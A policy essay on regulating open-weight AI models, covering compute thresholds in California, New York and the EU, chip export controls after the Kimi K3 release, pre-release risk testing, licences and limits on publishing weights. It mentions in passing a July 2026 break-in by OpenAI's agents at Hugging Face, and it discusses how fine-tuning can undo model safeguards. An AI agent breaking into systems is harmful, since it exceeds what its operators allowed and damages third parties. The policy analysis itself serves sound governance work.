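### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to a preceding model.

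The law is less clear about whether the original run can be someone else's. The words "preceding foundation model" aren't limited to a developer's own models, which suggests that another company's compute can count toward making a model a frontier model. But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which the law defines as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The more natural reading is that a company has no duties under SB 53 unless its own compute passes 10^26, even if the total compute behind its model does. A court could still read the two definitions differently.

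Covered developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models "trained using greater than 10^26 computational operations" if the compute cost more than $100 million. Its definition didn't mention fine-tuning or RL, although a separate clause covered some models distilled from frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced much of the bill with provisions modelled on California's, so later training such as fine-tuning and RL should count in New York too. As in California, it is uncertain whether compute used by another developer counts.

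None of this affects Composer or Tenet yet. Even with the original developer's compute included, the estimates for both Composer models are well under 10^26 FLOP, and Tenet's total probably is too. But Cursor's announced from-scratch model would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, at ten times Composer 2.5's total, and none of that compute would be another developer's.

### The 2025 export rule on model weights

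The United States briefly had a federal rule that dealt directly with published models, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It controlled exports of the weights of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to develop (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, 2025). It also expanded controls on chips.

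The weight controls applied only to closed models, so anyone could publish weights. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since a foreign buyer could download something better. The reach of the controls therefore depended partly on what other developers had already released. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

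### Relative, cumulative or capability-based tests

A relative test such as the EU's works well for identifying the company responsible for a change. It exempts the many developers who make small adjustments, and developers can add the same amount of data before becoming providers, whether the model they start from is small or large.

The law can treat the same amount of added compute differently depending on the starting model. An additional 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP would equal about 42% of the compute used to train K2.5, but at most 26% of that used to train K3. Only the developer building on K2.5 would become a provider, although the one building on K3 would probably have the more capable model.

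The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a model has changed. The brief fine-tuning that produced s1 nearly doubled its starting model's score on a mathematics competition. A long run of continued pretraining on familiar kinds of text could pass the one-third threshold and change the model much less.

A cumulative test counts all the compute used to train the finished model, no matter who used it. That makes sense if the concern is what the model can do. But used alone, the test would make anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold responsible for a frontier-scale system, even if the fine-tuning took only seven chip-hours. It also requires knowing how much compute the original developer used, which the developer may never have published.

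Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind resources that a developer gets free from others, including open-weight models, because reliable information about how others made these resources is often missing and anyone can already obtain, without effort, the abilities they provide. But they want regulators to count nearly everything the developer does itself, including abandoned versions of a model and the training of any teacher used for distillation. They criticise DeepSeek's reported cost of under $6 million for V3 because it left out the training of R1, the model that V3 learned from.

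Casper and colleagues' count is almost the reverse of the EU's cumulative count. For Composer 2, the Commission would include K2.5's training compute but leave out failed experiments whose only result was what Cursor's engineers learned. Casper and colleagues would include those experiments, and would leave out K2.5 if Cursor got it free. But they might still count K2.5, because they include resources obtained through purchases and partnerships, and Cursor used K2.5 under a commercial partnership.

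They make a possible exception for models the same developer released shortly before, for instance within six months, and treat formal partners as a single developer. They also accept that counting only the modifier's compute would miss cases where a modest amount of further training substantially changes a highly capable model.

For such cases they point to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, though they don't endorse it. The bill had a second, lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tuning a model it already covered. The compute figure was close to a third of the bill's main threshold of 10^26, but because it was a fixed amount, nobody would have needed to know the original model's compute to apply it.

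Casper and colleagues also propose a separate threshold for cost, because compute doesn't measure all the work that goes into a model. Having people write text, for example, can be expensive but uses no training compute. This matters for a model like Tenet, since Harvey paid for legal expertise as well as chips. Casper and colleagues would exclude work done only to reduce risks to society, so that developers have no reason to do less of it, but developers would have to justify each exclusion.

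A capability test avoids the question of whose compute to count. In principle, the AI Act already uses capability to define the models of most concern, which are those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model belongs in this category, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The regulator could test a modified model without reconstructing its history.

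However, a capability test can only be run once the model exists. Scores also depend on the set-up, and K3 got two different results on the same legal benchmark. A test can miss an ability that nobody thought to look for, and a thorough set of safety tests could cost a small developer far more than its fine-tuning did. The standard can also change, because the Commission doesn't tie "most advanced" to a fixed level.

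These objections are reasons to use compute to choose which modified models to examine, and capability tests to decide what their providers must do. Regulators would still need better information than Cursor's percentages. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports that auditors can check, with reasons for every estimate and exclusion. Such a report from Cursor would list continued pretraining, RL attempts and failed experiments separately, and state whether the 75% refers to FLOP, chip time or money.

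## Judging what control over compute still achieves once weights are published

A compute threshold only picks out models for closer examination. Export controls on chips, and checks on who rents them, aim to keep someone from getting an ability at all. That is harder once anyone can download a model that already has the ability. How much harder depends on four questions:

1. Whom does the government want to restrict? A foreign laboratory, a domestic company and a criminal group need different amounts of compute and have different ways of getting it.
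2. What does it want to keep them from doing?
3. Can a published model already do that? If not, would adding the ability take new pretraining, heavy RL or only light fine-tuning?
4. Could they get the compute for that work without the government noticing, or without its being able to stop them?

Controls on large training runs do not help a government keep a criminal group from using K3 for fraud and hacking. K3 already writes good code and fluent text, so the group needs no pretraining or RL. At most it needs light fine-tuning and enough chips to run the model, and Hyperstack rents out those chips for $64 an hour.

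Suppose instead that the government wants to keep a foreign laboratory from building a model clearly better than any published one. The laboratory can't download such a model, so it has to pretrain a larger network or run RL for months, and either takes thousands of advanced chips.

### How much compute each kind of work takes

The first five rows of this table use K3, Cursor's models, Tenet, the Portuguese models and s1 as examples.

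| Work | Compute, in FLOP | Hardware | Can chip or cloud controls reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining a new frontier model | 10^25 to 4 × 10^26 | Thousands to tens of thousands of chips for months | Yes, unless the developer smuggles chips or rents them abroad |
| RL on the scale of Composer 2 | 1.8 × 10^25 | About 7,600 B300s for two months | Yes, with the same exception |
| RL for one profession | 6 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^23 | 150 B300s for two months | Only if cloud companies check fairly small customers |
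| Continued pretraining in one language | About 10^21 | 800 hours on one H100 | No |
| Light fine-tuning | At most 2.5 × 10^19 | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | No |
| Running K3 for a small group | 2 × 10^17 per million tokens | 8 to 32 chips | Rarely |
| Serving K3 to a million people | 2 × 10^22 a day | About 2,400 H100s | Yes |

The last row assumes that each person's requests come to 100,000 tokens a day, and that the chips average 10% of their peak speed.

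Controls are strongest at the top and bottom of the table. In between, a cloud company would notice a customer who rented 150 B300s for two months, and a government could require the company to ask why. But a rule strict enough to cover Tenet would also cover a great many ordinary customers, and one strict enough to cover s1 would cover nearly all of them.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to hide than pretraining. The chips that generate a model's separate attempts at tasks hardly need to communicate with each other, so a developer can spread them over several small sites and keep only the training in one place. Prime Intellect assigned almost three-quarters of its servers to generating attempts. A government that watched only the largest data centres could miss most of such a run.

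### Whether published weights make training controls pointless

Some people think controls on training compute achieve little once weights are published. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post, cites the January 2025 export rule, which covered chips and some closed weights but not published ones. It argues that keeping chips out of a country does little if people there can download models trained on such chips elsewhere. *Geopolitical Considerations*, published by the US Commerce Department's NTIA when Llama 2 was a leading open-weight model, raised a similar worry. It warned that foreign developers also learn from a published model's design, which could undercut the purpose of chip controls.

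Others think compute still determines who can make the next starting model, run large-scale RL and serve many users. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, defended this view to Froman (2026) in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. He said that distillation lets a laboratory skip only part of training, and that K3 has to run on advanced chips, nearly all of them from American companies.

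Moonshot's experience supports him on the last point. Liu reports in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled* that in July 2026 the company suspended new subscriptions two days after launching K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Only Moonshot had the weights then. But the shortage limited Moonshot's sales more than the use of K3, because a week later the weights were public and companies with spare chips could serve the customers Moonshot couldn't, subject to the licence.

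The two views mostly concern different rows of the table. Published weights defeat compute controls meant to keep people from abilities that already exist, but they don't give anyone the compute to go well beyond those abilities or to offer them to millions of users.

The balance also depends on how much compute models need after training. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* cites tests in which K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Claude Opus 4.8. A company with a million such tasks a month would pay about $940,000 a month to use K3, even though the model is free to download. If future models get more of their ability from long reasoning during use, the download will save a smaller share of the total cost, and whoever controls large amounts of inference compute will have more influence over how widely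 a model spreads.

The same change makes training thresholds less reliable. Someone with one important problem could run K3 on it 1,000 times for about $940 and might get a result that would otherwise require a larger model, with no change in K3's training compute. Repeated attempts help most when the user can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and even there the benefit eventually levels off. A regulator could add inference compute to the threshold, but a model's legal status would then depend on how each person used it, which the publisher can't know in advance.

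### The dispute over chip controls after Kimi K3

K3 came close enough to the best American models to restart the argument about whether US export controls work. Days before it appeared, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier".

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the controls. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he wrote that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that the head of Nvidia disagreed with the White House's account.

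A Moonshot executive denied the distillation. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research told Liu that there wouldn't have been enough time for it, because access to the latest American models had been limited before K3's launch. Tom's Hardware, in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, relays a report that Moonshot linked Blackwell servers, the generation that includes the GB300, across several data centres. According to the same report, Moonshot runs the finished model on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

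Critics of the controls see K3 as evidence that the controls don't work. Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind, quoted in The Decoder, argues that the controls rest on the assumption that computing power determines capability. She says Moonshot built its own efficient software because it lacked chips. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, agrees that a talented team made up for much of the shortage, and adds that part of the restrictions is pointless because Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. In Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts*, analysts say the model underscored the limits of chip controls. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls on Washington to abandon any export controls that miss their aims and do serious damage elsewhere.

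Supporters draw the opposite lesson. McGuire estimates that China is six to eight months behind and says it is becoming more reliant on American technology to stay that close. He wants the US government to cut off the remaining access. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Huawei, China's main chip designer, is too far behind to fill the gap. It estimates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

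The argument is much the same as the one over DeepSeek in early 2025. DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s. Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the first controls, but they matched the restricted H100 in performance. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) pointed out that the Commerce Department noticed this mistake within a month but took a year to ban the chip. With an earlier ban, DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance. RAND concluded that DeepSeek's success revealed gaps in the early rules but did not show that such rules can't work.

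K3 can't settle the matter, because nobody knows what Moonshot would have built without the controls, or under controls without gaps. If the accusation about banned chips is true, enforcement failed, but the idea behind the controls looks sounder, since a company that could do without the best chips would have little reason to break the law to get them. If the accusation is false, K3 is much better evidence that skill can replace compute.

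K3 was also less of a departure from past progress than it seemed. Mowshowitz notes that its preliminary score on Epoch's capabilities index fell exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, and he attributes many of the model's gains to its size.

Training compute is steadier evidence than a single launch. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that, as of October 2026, the Chinese models with the most training compute had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is less than a third of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than a year earlier. Chinese laboratories therefore still seem short of compute, yet they have stayed within months of the frontier. The controls have probably limited how much they can train, while better methods, rented chips and perhaps distillation have prevented a wide gap in ability. A firmer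 answer would need reliable counts of the chips used for several generations of models.

Chip shortages may also increase the number of strong models that anyone can download. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks Chinese leaders tolerate such releases mainly because they don't see the danger. But he also attributes the strategy partly to the laboratories' lack of chips for serving customers, which would make the releases partly an unintended result of the export controls. Ball works for a company that sells closed models, but Kyle Chan, who doesn't, gave Krywko a similar explanation.

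### Dangerous abilities in modified models

A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, close accounts and update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these among the powers a developer loses over every downloaded copy. Before publishing a model, a developer therefore needs to know what other people could turn it into.

Before publishing gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, OpenAI estimated the worst-case risks by training a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Eric Wallace and colleagues report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's threshold for High risk in those fields. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

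Open-weight models scored almost as well as closed models on some tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance.

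These results are for 2025 models, and published models have improved a great deal since. Comparing each new release with the models already available can also miss a large increase in danger over a series of releases, because each model can pass the test by adding only a little.

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering text related to biological threats from the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of further training, holding up more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But they could still use such material if someone put it in the prompt, and a much larger model might infer more of it from the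 general science it had learned.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise finds filtering promising but concludes that no existing method gives reliable assurance for open-weight models. Developers have nonetheless begun to restrict their models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot did something similar with K3.1 Pro. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had said that hackers used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. How long the restrictions last will depend on whether the companies kept the knowledge out of the models or only trained them not to use it.

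Rules that apply only to large training runs will not cover people who undo such safeguards. Training a *Deep Ignorance* model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European threshold for the most advanced models. Even a modification that used many times more compute would be far below any limit now in force.

Large runs are a good place to build in protection, because only the developer that pretrains a model can leave material out of the pretraining data, and everyone who builds on the published weights starts with a model that wasn't trained on that material. A regulator that already examines large runs could ask what the developer filtered out and how well the protection holds up under further training, so that a rule about large runs would also help guard against small runs that start from those weights.

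### Who will pay for the next starting models

Reuse stays cheap only as long as someone else pays for pretraining and publishes the result. The companies that do this mostly earn their money in other ways. Moonshot sells subscriptions and access to its own servers, Alibaba runs a cloud business, and Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run the models. Any of them could stop publishing models if doing so no longer helped the rest of the business.

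Two of the largest suppliers have already withheld the weights of some models. Meta, whose Llama was once the usual starting point, moved to a closed model in 2026. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, whose Qwen replaced Llama, released the latest version of its flagship model without weights that autumn.

China's government may hold back more. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed requiring an export licence for the weights of some advanced models. ChinaTalk explains that a model would need one if it met any of three conditions:

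- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which no released Chinese model is thought to have reached
- at least two trillion weights, which K3 and three other Chinese models have
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

The limit on size would cover large mixture-of-experts models that look small when measured in FLOP, but a laboratory could also design its next model to stay just under that limit.

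The draft is milder than it first appears. It exempts technology already in the public domain and promises quick procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and paid interfaces. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing isn't cutting off the supply now but wants others to know that it can. The ministry took comments on the draft until 15 November.

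American developers have started to publish larger models, but the Chinese ones are still larger. Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, summarises a Hugging Face report from August. In five of seven months of 2026, the largest new open model from the United States had fewer than 130 billion weights, while the largest from China had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion. The exceptions were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion, and the startup Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, with 952 billion. Hugging Face counts Inkling among the American models that build on Chinese models or use other material from Chinese laboratories. Chen writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the story, but the figures come from Hugging Face.

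*Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 train from scratch, 19 start from published weights and 4 do both, so more than half depend on somebody else's pretraining.

If new releases stopped, existing weights would remain available but lose value to anyone trying to compete at the frontier. At Barnett's growth rates, a developer would need about ten times as much effective compute after a year to keep its position relative to the leaders. A law firm that only wants its files sorted could keep using K3 for much longer.

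### Assessing models before publication

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes basing how openly each model is released on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its intended setting. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban on open models but sees no reason to exempt them from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. McGuire expects that within a year the United States will apply the same pre-release rules to open and closed frontier models.

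Assessing a model before publication makes sense because the developer can still decide not to release it. The assessment also costs little compared with a frontier-scale training run. A compute threshold can exempt universities and small companies, which might otherwise stop publishing because of the expense.

The strongest objection is that testers can measure only what they manage to get a model to do at the time, while publication is permanent. Someone may later find a better way to train the model or give it better tools. A company that hosts its model can respond, but a publisher can't recall the weights, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses. Assessments therefore need to include deliberate retraining, as OpenAI's did, and leave a margin for later improvements. Foreign publishers are a further problem, because an American rule could keep an unassessed Moonshot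 model out of American products but couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing it.

### Licence terms

Licences cost the public almost nothing to enforce and can restrict large companies effectively. Moonshot's terms for K3 work because a cloud company has revenue and a reputation to lose, and has lawyers who read licences. A publisher could also use a licence to require anyone who offers a modified model to keep its safeguards or report serious incidents.

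But the people who most need restricting are the least likely to comply with a licence. A criminal group that downloads K3 won't identify itself, and Moonshot can't see what the group does with the file. Vague bans on harmful use can also deter cautious users, such as hospitals, that have good reasons to study dangerous subjects. Licence terms help divide responsibility among known companies, but they offer little protection against deliberate misuse.

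### Limits on publishing

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep weights open for its two lower tiers of models but not for the most capable tier. Withholding those weights is the only one of the four options that keeps a dangerous ability from spreading in the first place. It is hard to replace if an assessment finds such an ability and light fine-tuning could restore it despite any safeguard.

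Withholding weights would do a lot of harm, mainly to people outside the leading companies. Researchers need access to the weights to study how models work. The experiments on overtraining, for example, were possible because OLMo's developers had published copies of the model from throughout its training run. Startups would lose their means of entering markets that the largest companies already dominate. Harvey could not have trained Tenet if it had first needed to pretrain a model like K3.

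Smaller countries would lose even more. An article in Just Security, a site on law and security policy, argues that most governments, universities and startups will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch. The Ugandan project adapted a Qwen3 model in 64 chip-hours, and no local effort could have built a replacement for that model with so little compute. Open weights don't make such countries fully independent, because they still need chips and new releases from others. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that even Europe would only exchange one dependency for another if it adopted Chinese models uncritically. But a country that has downloaded a model can keep using it.

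A limit may also fail to improve safety. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that makes a different argument from the LessWrong post of the same title, says that closing access moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response to a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

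American law adds another difficulty. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections either way.

Many technology companies oppose limits on open weights. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) hosts calls open weights part of the foundation for American leadership in AI. Meta, OpenAI and Google signed it, although all three have reasons to keep their own best models closed. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. McGuire says nobody in Washington is pushing for one and officials are worried about Chinese models in particular.

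A narrow limit would avoid much of the damage, because projects in under-served languages and most academic studies usually start from models far below the frontier. The main losers would be companies like Cursor that use the strongest published model to compete with the leaders. That loss to competition matters, so a government should impose the limit only if it has evidence of a specific danger, rather than rely on a model's training compute or its developer's nationality.

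### Controlling the compute that runs a model

A government can also restrict the chips that run the weights, rather than the weights themselves. McGuire proposes three measures against Chinese models: barring American businesses from dealing with Chinese AI companies' own services, barring American cloud providers from hosting the models, and barring anyone in the world from running them on American chips. These measures would not punish individuals who downloaded a model for themselves. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discusses broader limits on who can run advanced models through the cloud, for what purposes and at what scale. It warns that such limits need allies' cooperation, because users will go wherever the rules are weakest.

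*The Open-Weight Paradox* favors controls built into the hardware, starting with voluntary pilot projects using chips that can provide proof of what they are running. It also calls for safeguards against political abuse, including independent audits and rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them.

A government can cut off access to models that run on a company's own servers, as it did in June 2026, but no official could have done the same to K3 after 27 July. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between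 U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, while Mythos remained available only to approved American institutions.

The episode also gives foreign users a reason to avoid American services. If the United States extended such controls to open models on American chips, customers abroad would have more reason to buy chips elsewhere, and Chinese manufacturers would gain the market they now lack. A ban would also be difficult to define. Tenet consists almost entirely of Moonshot's weights, but an American company trained and sells it. A cloud provider would have to inspect private workloads to find out whether a customer was running K3 under another name, and many organisations choose open weights to keep their data away from outsiders.

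The most serious objection is that these controls work mainly against large-scale use, and many dangerous uses are small. Cloud checks could keep a banned model out of products with millions of users. They might also stop someone from running thousands of copies at once, which matters if the danger comes from large numbers of automated attacks. They would do much less against a group that needs only one copy and can rent 32 chips through a front company.

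Controls on compute that leave out consumer hardware would do nothing to limit the use of a model that fits on a home computer. K3 is far too large to fit on one, but NVIDIA has already compressed a model with 74 billion weights to 22 gigabytes, small enough for a high-end gaming card. Once developers can fit an ability into a model of that size and publish it, a government would have to control consumer hardware to control who uses it.
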